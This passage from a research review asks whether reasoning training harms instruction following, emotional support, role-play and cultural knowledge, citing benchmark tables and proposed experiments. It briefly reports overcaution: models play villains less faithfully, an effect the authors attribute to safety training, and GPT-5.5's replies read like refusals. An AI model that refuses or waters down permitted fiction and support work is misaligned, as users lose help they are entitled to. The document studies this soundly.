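To test the effect of training, Fu and colleagues started with four Qwen2.5 base models and about 40,000 math problems. For SFT, they used 18,000 correct solutions written by QwQ-32B. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and one version added a reward of 0.1 for separating the reasoning from the answer. The table shows the percentage of MathIF prompts on which each model met all the constraints.

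| Base model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only | RL with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Compliance fell in 15 of the 16 trained models, but the drop was large only for Qwen2.5-7B, whose score halved after SFT. The other three base models met all the constraints on only about 10% of prompts before training, so their scores had little room to fall. A score of 10% on 420 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain any one of their drops of about 2 points.

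The small reward for marking off the reasoning recovered most of the instruction-following loss that reinforcement learning had caused in Qwen2.5-7B, though the model's mathematics average was 24.8 with the reward and 28.4 without it. Part of the loss may therefore have occurred because replies mixed working with the answer and the program checked both.

In a later experiment, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026, *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*) trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematics problems and found no fall on MathIF. The share of answers that met the constraints went from 25.0% to 25.3%, while the share of correct answers rose from 35.9% to 47.2%. In a related run, the model's average success on IFEval rose by 6.5 percentage points. Huan and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics left IFEval scores intact.

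Wei and colleagues did find a less visible loss. After training, the share of IFEval prompts for which the model gave at least one compliant answer in 32 tries was 9.8 points lower. The trained model tended to either succeed every time or fail every time. This matters for later training because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all pass or all fail.

### Reasoning before an ordinary reply

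In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how reasoning at the time of answering affects instruction following in 15 models. They asked most of the models to think through the constraints step by step before replying. On IFEval, accuracy fell for every model prompted this way except Mixtral. Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Every model did worse on ComplexBench, though DeepSeek-V3 lost only a tenth of a point.

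These losses mostly come from asking ordinary assistants to reason, not from training them to. The gaps are much smaller in the two comparisons that involve reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% on IFEval with its thinking mode on. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

Li, Yu and colleagues read more than 1,500 replies to find out what went wrong. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual requests, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when it focused on content and left out a simple rule, or when the model added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply meant to be entirely in another language.

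Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. They measured how much attention each answer token gave to the words stating the constraints. This attention was usually lower after reasoning, and it fell further when reasoning made the answer worse.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. Attention weights add up to 1, so if a model spread them evenly over a context of 100 tokens, each token would get 1/100. After 900 tokens of reasoning, each would get 1/1,000. The larger drop in the failed cases is more informative, but it doesn't prove that lower attention caused the failures. If spreading attention over more tokens were the main problem, longer reasoning should do more harm, but Li, Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning length and harm. Their result may differ from Fu and colleagues' because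 thinking about an IFEval prompt takes far less text than solving a competition problem.

They tried four remedies:

- Showing the model a few worked examples gave mixed results and cut Llama-3.1-70B's IFEval score from 77.3% to 44.5%.
- Asking the model to check and revise its answer raised Qwen2.5-7B from 57.7% to 74.3%, well above its 63.6% without reasoning. However, this made most models worse on ComplexBench.
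- Letting the model decide whether to reason helped moderately, but models chose to reason too often.
- Training a separate classifier to make that decision gave the most consistent gains. Most models still scored slightly below their level without reasoning, so the classifier's main benefit was to avoid reasoning where it did harm.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by switching thinking mode on and off in the same models and scoring only the final answer. With thinking on, the share of IFEval prompts where the model met every constraint fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points for five Qwen3 models. For four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, it stayed the same or rose by up to 3.3 points.

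The average changes are small, but between 10% and 24% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Thinking helped with constraints that require planning, such as a total word count. It hurt with constraints on exact form, which a single slip can break, such as writing without commas or ending on an exact phrase. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the Hunyuan models are the fairer test. All four improved on the planning group, by 11 to 20 points, and got worse on the exact-form group, by 5 to 10.

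Much of the loss on instructions about exact form comes from longer final answers, which offer more chances to make a mistake. The Qwen3 models lost 8.5 points overall, but only about 2 points when Senthil Kumar compared answers of similar length.

### Three possible causes

A reasoning model may break constraints for three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Remedy | What it predicts |
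|---|---|---|
| The model forgets the constraints during long working | Repeat them just before the answer | Failures increase with length, even when problems are equally hard |
| Training never rewarded the constraints | Add them to the reward | Mathematics training leaves compliance flat, and some training on constraints raises it |
| The constraints conflict with getting the answer right | Accept a compromise | Compliant answers are less often correct, even after training on both |

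To counter forgetting, Fu and colleagues repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then met all of them on 59.3% of prompts, up from 43.8%, with no change to its weights. Its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%, which could mean that meeting the constraints conflicts with answering correctly, or that interrupting its reasoning hurt its answers. The reminder helped two weaker models much less and lowered their correctness more, so forgetting can't be their only problem.

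*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more support. It trained models to follow instructions in their reasoning as well as in their answers, using two small sets of added weights, one active during the reasoning and the other during the answer. With the answer weights alone, Qwen3-8B met 61.2% of the MathIF constraints in its final answers, about the same as without the training. With both sets it met 76.4%. The improvement therefore came from reasoning that followed instructions better, perhaps because the model kept the instructions in view. The training sometimes lowered performance on the task itself.

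Reasoning models rarely follow instructions about their reasoning without being trained to do so. On *ReasonIF* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, GPT-OSS-20B complied 11% of the time before fine-tuning and 27% after.

But a model can remember a constraint and still break it. Senthil Kumar measured how relevant the Qwen3 models' reasoning was to each constraint. For the planning group, this relevance had almost no relationship to whether the answer complied. On average, the reasoning was most relevant in the 39 cases where thinking had turned a pass into a fail.

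The evidence is stronger for the explanation that training didn't reward models for following constraints, because several groups have added that reward and measured the result. Wei and colleagues trained a copy of their base model on constraints instead of mathematics, and its compliance on MathIF rose from 25.0% to 43.1%. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) mixed constraints with mathematics and science problems in one round of reinforcement learning. The IFEval score of a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 61.7 to 71.7. Its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0, although its AIME scores fell by 1 to 3 points.

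*Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) presents RAIF, a method from a team at Tencent for training models to reason about instructions. The team had noticed that ordinary models asked to reason about a complicated instruction often just paraphrased it. RAIF generates instructions with several linked constraints and gives full reward for meeting all of them, partial reward for meeting some, and a penalty for meeting none. It also filters out answers with shallow reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way gained 11.74% across seven benchmarks and performed about as well as an 8-billion-parameter model. Reasoning therefore does not have to make models worse at following instructions, provided the training rewards reasoning about them.

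### How much do constraints conflict with correct answers?

Most of the 23 models tested on MathIF solved fewer problems when the prompt included constraints. R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost 17 points, but QwQ-32B lost only 2 on the same prompts. If the constraints themselves made the problems much harder, strong models' losses should have been closer together.

Fu and colleagues also point out that few answers were both correct and compliant, and suggest that models sacrifice one goal for the other. But few answers would be both even if correctness and compliance were unrelated. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics-trained model, 47.2% of MathIF answers were correct and 25.3% were compliant, so 0.472 × 0.253 = 11.9% would be both if the two were unrelated. The actual figure was 11.8%. For the copy trained on constraints, the expected figure was 16.2% and the actual figure was 14.8%, which suggests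 at most a slight conflict. This calculation could miss some conflict, because easy problems make both correctness and compliance more likely and so increase the overlap.

Wei and colleagues found that a model trained on mathematics and then on following constraints lost much of its gain in mathematics. A strong KL penalty prevented most of that loss but gave the smallest improvement in instruction following.

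The first few words of the model's answers caused much of the problem. The model trained on constraints tended to begin competition problems with "Answer" and state a result before working it out. When the researchers forced it to open with step-by-step working, it solved more problems within 32 attempts. This suggests that constraint training had encouraged the habit, since nothing in that training rewarded careful working. Ren, He and colleagues included mathematics in the same training round, which may be why their model lost so little.

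On current evidence, the lack of rewards for following instructions explains more of the problem in open models than a conflict between reasoning and following instructions does. Forgetting the instructions matters most when the reasoning is long.

### Does the gap persist in newer models?

Grok 4.20 with reasoning led the instruction-following benchmark IFBench in 2026 with a score of 82.9%, ahead of Grok 4.3 at 81.3%, according to Ai2, the research institute that created the benchmark. Models trained to reason can therefore follow instructions well, though even the leader failed about one test in six.

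Ai2 also reported that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training on coding and tool use. IFBench scores clustered by developer, and the ranking did not match Artificial Analysis's index of general intelligence. This fits the neglect view, because compliance seems to depend on whether a developer works on it. But the scores are for finished products, so we can't tell from them whether reasoning training caused a loss.

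Thinking mode can still hurt performance when exact form matters. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests precise operations on individual characters, which are close to the kind of constraint that Senthil Kumar found vulnerable. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it. For Gemma4-31B, thinking made almost no difference on most tasks.

### Telling the causes apart

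In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of one capable assistant on the same mathematics problems, with the same amount of computing. They would reward one copy only for correct answers. For the other, they would add constraints to some of the prompts and give full reward only for correct answers that also met any constraints. They would then test each copy twice, once with a reminder of the constraints before the final answer and once with a neutral sentence of the same length instead.

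If forgetting is the main cause, the reminder should make the first copy comply almost as often as the second, and the neutral sentence should not. If missing rewards are the main cause, the reminder should help little, and the second copy should comply far more often than the first while solving as many problems. If there is a conflict, the second copy should give fewer correct answers than the first, even after long training.

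Researchers could also test for conflict by sampling many answers to each prompt and checking whether the compliant ones are less often correct. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the effect of differences in difficulty between prompts. Wei and colleagues have already sampled 16 answers to each of 290 MathIF prompts, so they could make this comparison without further training.

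## Do warmth, emotional support and role-play suffer?

Leading models differ in how attentively they respond to someone in distress, but there is little evidence so far that reasoning training explains the difference. Turning thinking mode on or off has small and inconsistent effects on warmth and role-play. The effect of the training itself is less certain, because few researchers have tested the same assistant before and after training.

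### Knowing when not to give advice

Someone who writes, "My mother died in March and I still can't open her post," may want practical help or an acknowledgement of how hard it is.

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months, on emotional support. In each test, GPT-5.5 played a person in difficulty, such as an estranged daughter in mourning or an exhausted junior lawyer, and talked with the model for three turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the model from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, including matching the user's tone, naming their feelings accurately, remembering what they had said earlier, responding safely, and "advice restraint", which means knowing when to listen instead of advising.

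The leading models averaged 8.28 on advice restraint and 9.60 on safety. On Huang, Liu and colleagues' scoreboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.17 on advice restraint but only 7.95 on matching the user's tone, which is inconsistent with their claim that advice restraint is the lowest-scoring dimension for every leading model.

### The fall from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5

Most new models did about as well as their predecessors on advice restraint, or better, but GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on the 26 scenarios both completed (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17). The next largest fall across 26 comparisons of successive models was 0.47 points, from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6.

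The average over all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32. A drop of 2.44 on one dimension lowers that average by 0.27, and gains in remembering earlier details (0.56) and giving specific reassurance (0.23) offset much of what GPT-5 lost elsewhere. A developer who looked only at the average would probably have missed the larger drop.

A count of phrases such as "have you tried" supports the judge's scores. GPT-5 offered unrequested advice in about 35% of its turns, compared with 18% for GPT-4.1. The fall in scores persisted when other models played the user, but was smaller, averaging 1.77 points.

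This decline between two product generations is not clear evidence for the damage view, even though GPT-5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.1 is not. GPT-5.4 also reasons, but it regained 1.71 points and scored only 0.65 below GPT-4.1. GPT-4o, which many users missed after GPT-5 replaced it, is not a reasoning model, yet its August 2024 version showed even less advice restraint than GPT-5.

### What one instruction can restore

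Huang, Liu and colleagues then repeated the scenarios with an extra instruction to reflect and validate the user's feelings, and not to advise unless asked. They put it in the system prompt, the standing directions that a developer gives a model.

| Model | Advice restraint by default | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4.13 | 8.33 | +4.20 |
| GPT-5 | 5.91 | 9.32 | +3.46 |
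| GPT-5.4 | 7.53 | 9.63 | +2.10 |
| GLM-5 | 8.70 | 9.70 | +1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.63 | 9.58 | +0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 9.02 | +0.75 |

(The researchers calculated each change from matched scenarios, so GPT-5's differs slightly from the gap between its two averages.)

GPT-5 showed more restraint with the instruction than GPT-4.1 did without it. GPT-5 therefore still had the ability but did not use it by default, which makes this a case of suppression.

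The size of the effect depends on the judge. When GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 scored the same conversations, the improvements were 1.67 and 1.50, less than half the improvement in Claude's scores. All three judges scored the instructed replies highly, but the other two also gave GPT-5's default replies between 8.1 and 8.5, while Claude gave them 5.91. The fall from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 might also be smaller with those two judges.

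A company that builds a support app can add such an instruction for its users, but someone who opens a general chatbot after a bad day probably won't think to add one. The test conversations were also short, so it is unclear whether one instruction would still work an hour into a conversation.

### A retracted finding about reasoning

An earlier version of the same paper claimed that reasoning makes models worse at advice restraint. The claim rested on three pairs of models:

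| Reasoning model | Chat model | Difference in advice restraint |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-5.4 | −2.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.92 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | −2.74 |

Huang, Liu and colleagues later recognised that the models in each pair differ in more than reasoning. OpenAI released o3 well before GPT-5.4, for example, and chat models improved a great deal in between. An early reasoning model, o1, beat GPT-4 Turbo, a chat model of its own time, on all nine dimensions by an average of 0.85 points.

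For a cleaner test, the researchers ran 11 models on about 26 scenarios each, with thinking switched on and off. Advice restraint did not fall significantly with thinking on in any model, and it rose significantly in Claude Opus 4.5 (+0.33), Gemini 2.5 Flash (+1.15) and Qwen3.5-27B (+1.51). The average effect was +0.17, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.17 to +0.57. Without the two largest gains, the average was −0.09, still close to zero. The researchers withdrew their claim and published the old and new results side by side.

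They were right to withdraw it, although only one judge scored these conversations and the results for individual models are imprecise. For Qwen3-32B, the interval runs from −1.41 to +0.33, so thinking could still make that model noticeably worse.

But the new test can't show that reasoning training is harmless, because switching thinking off doesn't undo the training. If the training had made a model quicker to give advice, the model could be just as quick with thinking off as with it on, and the test would find no difference.

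The original pairs don't fill this gap. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both have a thinking mode, so they must have had reasoning training too, and a lack of it can't explain why they did better than o3 and R1. The GLM pair is more informative because both models come from one developer and are the same size. It also shows the largest difference of the three pairs. If the developer made GLM-Z1 by training GLM-4 further, much of that difference could be a loss caused by the further training.

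### Preference training as a possible cause

Huang, Liu and colleagues suspect that preference training is the cause. Raters tend to reward answers that solve a problem, so a model trained hard on their ratings may learn to offer solutions even to people who only want to be heard. They present this as a hypothesis because they can't test it without access to OpenAI's training. GPT-4o's low score fits the hypothesis well. The recovery under instruction fits too, but it could also occur in a model that had learned from mathematics to treat every message as a problem to solve.

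It is also unclear how well the scores reflect what people in distress would think. When the researchers applied their scoring to real support conversations between people, the combined LLM scores correlated with the participants' own ratings at only about 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A different measure, which handles tied ratings better, gave 0.15. The researchers point out that people agree with one another only slightly more, at about 0.45. However, Claude's agreement with the other LLM judges on these conversations was 0.75 or higher. LLM judges evidently share a standard that people do not, so their agreement about GPT-5 is limited evidence of how its users felt.

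### Why other tests favour reasoning models

Reasoning models look better on two other benchmarks. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates users from 100 profiles, each with a personality, a problem and a goal. One model tracks the user's private thoughts, another writes the user's messages, and a third rates the conversation from the user's point of view on ten dimensions, from 1 to 5. The 11 reasoning models averaged 3.67, compared with 2.87 for the six general-purpose models without reasoning.

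Several of those six are older or smaller, so the averages exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are a fairer comparison because both come from the same base model. QwQ, the reasoning model, scored 3.89 and the ordinary assistant scored 2.46. However, Qwen3-235B, which gave the ratings, also got the highest score, 4.13, and it may favour replies that resemble its own.

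GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o overall, but not on warmth:

| Dimension in EmoHarbor | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving the problem | 2.98 | 3.64 |
| Suiting the reply to the user | 2.79 | 3.80 |
| Improving the user's mood | 3.09 | 3.31 |
| Empathy | 3.70 | 3.66 |
| Sounding human | 3.96 | 3.90 |

*HEART* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Models and people each wrote the next reply in 300 support conversations, and LLM judges compared the replies in pairs. GPT-5 won 85.9% of its comparisons and o3 won 79.1%, while GPT-4o won 48.5%. On sounding like a thoughtful person, though, GPT-5 ranked below the much smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. (Hippocratic AI, a company that helped write the study, makes the model that came second overall.)

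Across 15 models, ratings in *HEART* correlated at 0.70 with an index of general ability that includes mathematics and coding. That is hard to reconcile with a severe trade-off between reasoning and emotional support, although developers may have improved both at once. The correlation is also imperfect, as Gemini 3 Pro has the same index score as o3 but won only 45.2% of its comparisons.

These results conflict less with GPT-5's low advice restraint than they seem to. Ye and colleagues reward progress on the user's problem, and *HEART* rewards moving the conversation forward, for example with a concrete next step. Huang, Liu and colleagues deduct marks for unsolicited advice. A model that is quick to suggest solutions could therefore do well on the first two tests and badly on the third. Which result matters more depends on what the user wanted.

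### Understanding feelings and responding to them

Thinking may help a model work out what someone feels without making its reply any warmer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, tested 17 models in conversations of up to ten turns with a simulated user. At each turn, the model had to identify the user's emotion and unspoken aim, and separately write a reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the replies. The researchers tested two Gemma-4 models with thinking off and on, with these results for users based on long written descriptions:

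| Measure (0 to 100) | Gemma-4-31B, off → on | Gemma-4-26B, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy of the reply | 69.5 → 68.7 | 66.7 → 70.5 |
| Natural, human-like conversation | 88.7 → 86.6 | 87.1 → 89.1 |
| Identifying the user's emotion | 13.8 → 71.6 | 14.1 → 72.8 |
| Identifying the unspoken aim | 30.4 → 77.0 | 27.8 → 77.5 |

The gains in identifying emotions and aims were large, but they depended on how the researchers described the users. When they described users with a list of attributes such as age and occupation, thinking left the larger model's accuracy on emotion almost unchanged, at about 33%. The researchers also used a separate prompt to ask the model about the user, so what it inferred there may not have influenced its reply.

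The changes in empathy are too small and inconsistent to show an effect. In a check on 46 conversations, replacing the judge changed some models' empathy scores by much more, with shifts ranging from a 61-point fall to a 31-point rise. GPT-5.5 had the lowest empathy score with both kinds of user, at 57.0 and 55.9 in the main results. Gong and colleagues attribute this to replies that read like refusals or like those of an agent carrying out a task. Two versions of Gemini that also reason before replying scored between 67.8 and 75.0, so reasoning alone doesn't explain GPT-5.5's result.

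The thinking a model shows users can also affect how warm it seems. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people rated a chatbot's empathy at 55.6 on average when it displayed emotionally supportive thinking and 45.8 when it displayed no thinking. Two products with equally warm replies could therefore get different ratings because one hides its reasoning.

### Staying in character

The evidence of harm is somewhat stronger for role-play, at least in early reasoning models. In *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, Feng, Dou and Kong (2025) tested 24 models on six benchmarks. They asked 17 ordinary models to play characters, both directly and after reasoning step by step. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on the other two.

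To find out why, Feng and colleagues examined cases where reasoning had made a Qwen assistant worse at role-play. They concluded that the model divided its attention between reasoning and acting, and that the formal style of its reasoning carried over into the character's speech. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo plays the pirate Jack Sparrow, who has just heard that his boat is gone. Without reasoning, he insists that it is only "temporarily misplaced". With reasoning, he accepts that it was stolen and says he will steal it back. The researchers consider the second reply less true to the character.

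But some of these benchmarks test skills other than role-play. One of the largest drops came on a multiple-choice test about characters' motives, where Qwen2.5-72B's score fell from 62.9 to 48.8. On CharacterEval, where a reward model scores replies written in character, the same model's score fell only from 3.21 to 3.10, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 2.52 to 2.58.

Feng and colleagues also tested reasoning models, including o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and found that they generally did poorly. Models trained to imitate R1's reasoning did worse at role-play than the models they were built from. This is the most direct evidence of a real loss in role-play, and it matches the earlier finding that imitating long reasoning can harm instruction following. It shows less about the effects of reinforcement learning, because the imitating models were trained with SFT.

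Later models show almost no effect from thinking mode. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked models to play 800 fictional characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels. An LLM judge deducted between 1 and 5 points for each inconsistency with the character, and the researchers calculated a score:

score = 5 − 0.5 × total deductions − 0.1 × largest deduction + 0.15 × number of turns

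A character who speaks six times and has one 4-point inconsistency scores 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5. The table shows average scores for seven models with thinking off and on.

| Type of character | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| Egoist | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| Villain | 2.59 | 2.57 |

The largest difference is 0.05, or about a tenth of one deduction point. The character's morality mattered about ten times as much. Models often replaced a villain's scheming with open aggression. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, turned a tense negotiation between two manipulative rulers into a shouting match. Yi and colleagues attribute this weakness to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation even in fiction. They did not compare models before and after safety training, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

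DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 at playing villains (2.62 versus 2.41), although DeepSeek had said in January 2025 that R1 was worse at complex role-play. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so these may not be the versions it had compared. But the result suggests that any weakness in R1's role-play did not extend to every kind of character.

### Working out what other people believe

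Conversation also depends on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In a typical test, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a shelf. The tester then asks where Anna thinks the keys are (a first-order question) or where Ben thinks Anna will look (a second-order question).

These questions have checkable answers, so developers can use them for RLVR. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way learns a general skill. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) trained a small model on several of these tests and concluded that the model had not learned a general skill.

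Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, suggest that poor training data explains much of the disagreement. They found shortcuts in four of eight popular datasets. In Hi-ToM, one of the four, a simple rule about where an object was when a certain character left the scene gives the right answer 95% of the time. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on ExploreToM, another dataset with shortcuts, raised its accuracy there from 62.0% to 94.3% but lowered its accuracy on Hi-ToM from 43.6% to 35.3%.

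Training on OpenToM, a dataset without obvious shortcuts, worked better. Reinforcement learning with reasoning raised the model's accuracy on that dataset from 46.4% to 89.1%. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83.1%, and reinforcement learning without reasoning reached 78.7%. A model trained only on first-order questions also improved on second-order ones, from 45.7% to 74.3%.

Gains on other datasets were smaller. Reinforcement learning on OpenToM raised accuracy on ToMATO, which also lacks obvious shortcuts, from 67.5% to 70.4%, while SFT lowered it to 56.8%. Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy on ExploreToM from 62.0% to 71.0%, but a model can do well on that dataset without any theory of mind. Zhong and colleagues therefore show that the skill transfers to some extent, but this falls well short of a general theory of mind.

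Their results partly support the neglect view, because they show that answer-only rewards can teach social inference if the training questions require it. None of the training questions were mathematical, so the results don't show how mathematics training affects social inference. A model that can infer what someone believes also won't necessarily reply kindly, and emotion was the only category of ToMATO questions where SFT did slightly better than reinforcement learning.

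### What would settle the matter

The least expensive useful experiment would be to run the emotional-support scenarios and a role-play test on Olmo 3's public checkpoints from each stage, which requires no new training. If the model's restraint in giving advice falls after preference training and then stays level through RLVR, that would support the explanation Huang, Liu and colleagues favour. A fall during RLVR would suggest that RLVR is responsible instead, but the exact cause would remain unclear because that stage mixes mathematics and chat.

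To separate the causes, researchers would need to train three copies of an assistant that already listens well. One would get RLVR on mathematics alone, another would get preference training that rewards general helpfulness, and the third would get preference training from raters who had said beforehand whether they wanted advice or a listener. Researchers would test each copy with thinking on and off, and with and without the instruction to listen. If mathematics training causes the decline, the first copy should become worse at listening even with thinking off. If rewarding general helpfulness causes it, the second copy should get worse and the third should not.

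For at least part of the test, the people in the conversations should rate the model themselves. They should talk for much longer than three turns, say at the start what kind of support they want, and rate the model again the next day. For role-play, readers who know a character well could compare unlabelled scenes from each copy, including long ones in which the character has to lie, lose an argument or refuse to help.

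## Do cultural knowledge and sensitivity suffer?

Few researchers have tested whether reasoning training makes models worse at dealing with different cultures, and nobody seems to have isolated the effect of mathematics. One Japanese model lost some social judgement after training that was mostly mathematics and code. The evidence that models lose knowledge is weak, and much of it comes from tests with little connection to culture. The best-documented effect is that reasoning models tend to write their reasoning in English, whatever language the user writes in.

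Cultural competence has at least three parts. Suppose a Korean office worker asks, in Korean, how to turn down a manager's invitation to a company dinner. A good answer requires knowing what such dinners mean in a Korean office, judging which excuses would be acceptable, and writing in Korean at the right level of politeness. Korean marks politeness in sentence endings. *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, distinguishes a formal polite style, used with strangers or to show respect, from an informal polite style common in everyday speech.

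A model can do well at one of these parts and fail at another. *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark that builds each question from specific cultural norms, found a gap between knowing norms and reasoning with them.

### Cultural knowledge

Harmon and colleagues sorted their multiple-choice questions into categories, including "culture". Models trained for reasoning from a base model forgot little overall but a lot in this category. The table shows the percentage of questions each model forgot or gained, after correcting for guessing.

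| Base model | Trained into | Culture, forgotten | Culture, gained | Liberal arts, forgotten | All categories, forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary assistant | 15.2 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 15.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 18.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary assistant | 25.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 10.8 |
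| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 29.0 | 2.8 | 9.4 | 9.3 |

The ordinary assistants lost almost as much cultural knowledge as the reasoning models did. The two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 lost about 4 points more than the assistants built from the same base models, so reasoning training can explain only a small part of the loss.

The category's name is also misleading for this question. It contains just two tests, both from BIG-Bench Hard. One asks whether an invented sentence about an athlete is plausible, and the other asks which film a person would enjoy, given others they liked. A model could fail both and still know Korean dining etiquette. Questions about world religions are in the liberal arts category, where QwQ-32B forgot only 3.1%.

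Differences in prompts may also explain some of the forgetting, as they did with Qwen2.5-Coder. The base models were given worked examples before each question, while the trained models had no examples to show what counted as "plausible" or as a good recommendation. This would lower the scores of both ordinary assistants and reasoning models, which fits the table.

The comparison is fairer when training starts from a finished assistant, because then neither model is given examples. Three 32-billion-parameter models with light reasoning training forgot between 3.7% and 7.5% of the culture questions and gained between 4.6% and 7.5%. Smaller models did worse. The 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 forgot 12.1% and gained 5.7%, and OpenThinker3-7B, which had much more training, forgot 16.4% and gained 4.0%.

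The clearest sign that training on mathematics can displace this kind of knowledge comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that received extra pretraining on mathematical text. It lost the ability to answer 20.0% of the liberal arts questions, which cover subjects such as history, sociology and religion, and gained the ability to answer only 1.6%. The matching model with extra pretraining on code lost 7.0%. All these base models were prompted with worked examples, so a change of prompt can't explain the difference. The loss occurred before any reinforcement learning, so a developer who checked for losses only during that stage would miss it.

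### Cultural questions with thinking on and off

*x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with thinking mode off and on, using two English benchmarks. FORK covers food customs, and CulturalBench has 1,696 human-written and human-checked questions about 45 regions.

| Model | FORK, off → on | CulturalBench, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.8 → 78.8 | 84.6 → 89.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.6 → 73.7 | 68.8 → 70.9 |
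| Qwen3-14B | 74.5 → 73.9 | 75.5 → 78.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.3 → 81.9 | 78.8 → 81.3 |

Thinking helped all four models on CulturalBench and did little harm on FORK. As with warmth and role-play, these results show the effect of reasoning before an answer but do not show the effect of reasoning training.

Ye and colleagues also argue that skill at mathematics and skill at cultural questions are separate. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 60.1 on school mathematics in ten languages, compared with 40.4 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but it scored 38.6 on CulturalBench, compared with 57.2 for the Llama version. DeepSeek trained both on the same 800,000 examples, so the differences probably come from the models it started with. The Qwen version started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that could already no longer answer a fifth of the liberal arts questions.

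### Judging what is acceptable

Some tests require the model to make a judgement instead of recalling a fact. *CURE* (2025) describes one such test, NormAd, which contains 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries. For each story, the model says whether a character's behaviour is acceptable in that country. None of the studies discussed here tested a model on NormAd before and after reasoning training.

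The nearest matched comparison uses opinion surveys. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, told models to answer the World Values Survey as a person from one of 18 countries. They then compared the answers with the most common answer in that country:

score = (1 − distance from the majority's answers ÷ largest possible distance) × 100

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. If every question had four options, a score of 65 would mean the model was typically off by about one option, and each point would correspond to 0.03 of an option.

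Reasoning training went with a slightly higher score for Llama and a slightly lower one for Qwen. R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 64.1, compared with 63.0 for the ordinary Llama assistant, while R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 65.6, compared with 66.6 for the ordinary Qwen assistant. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen reasoning model may have forgotten something, but a one-point gap is too small to support much of an explanation. They also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, which could have cut off some of the reasoning.

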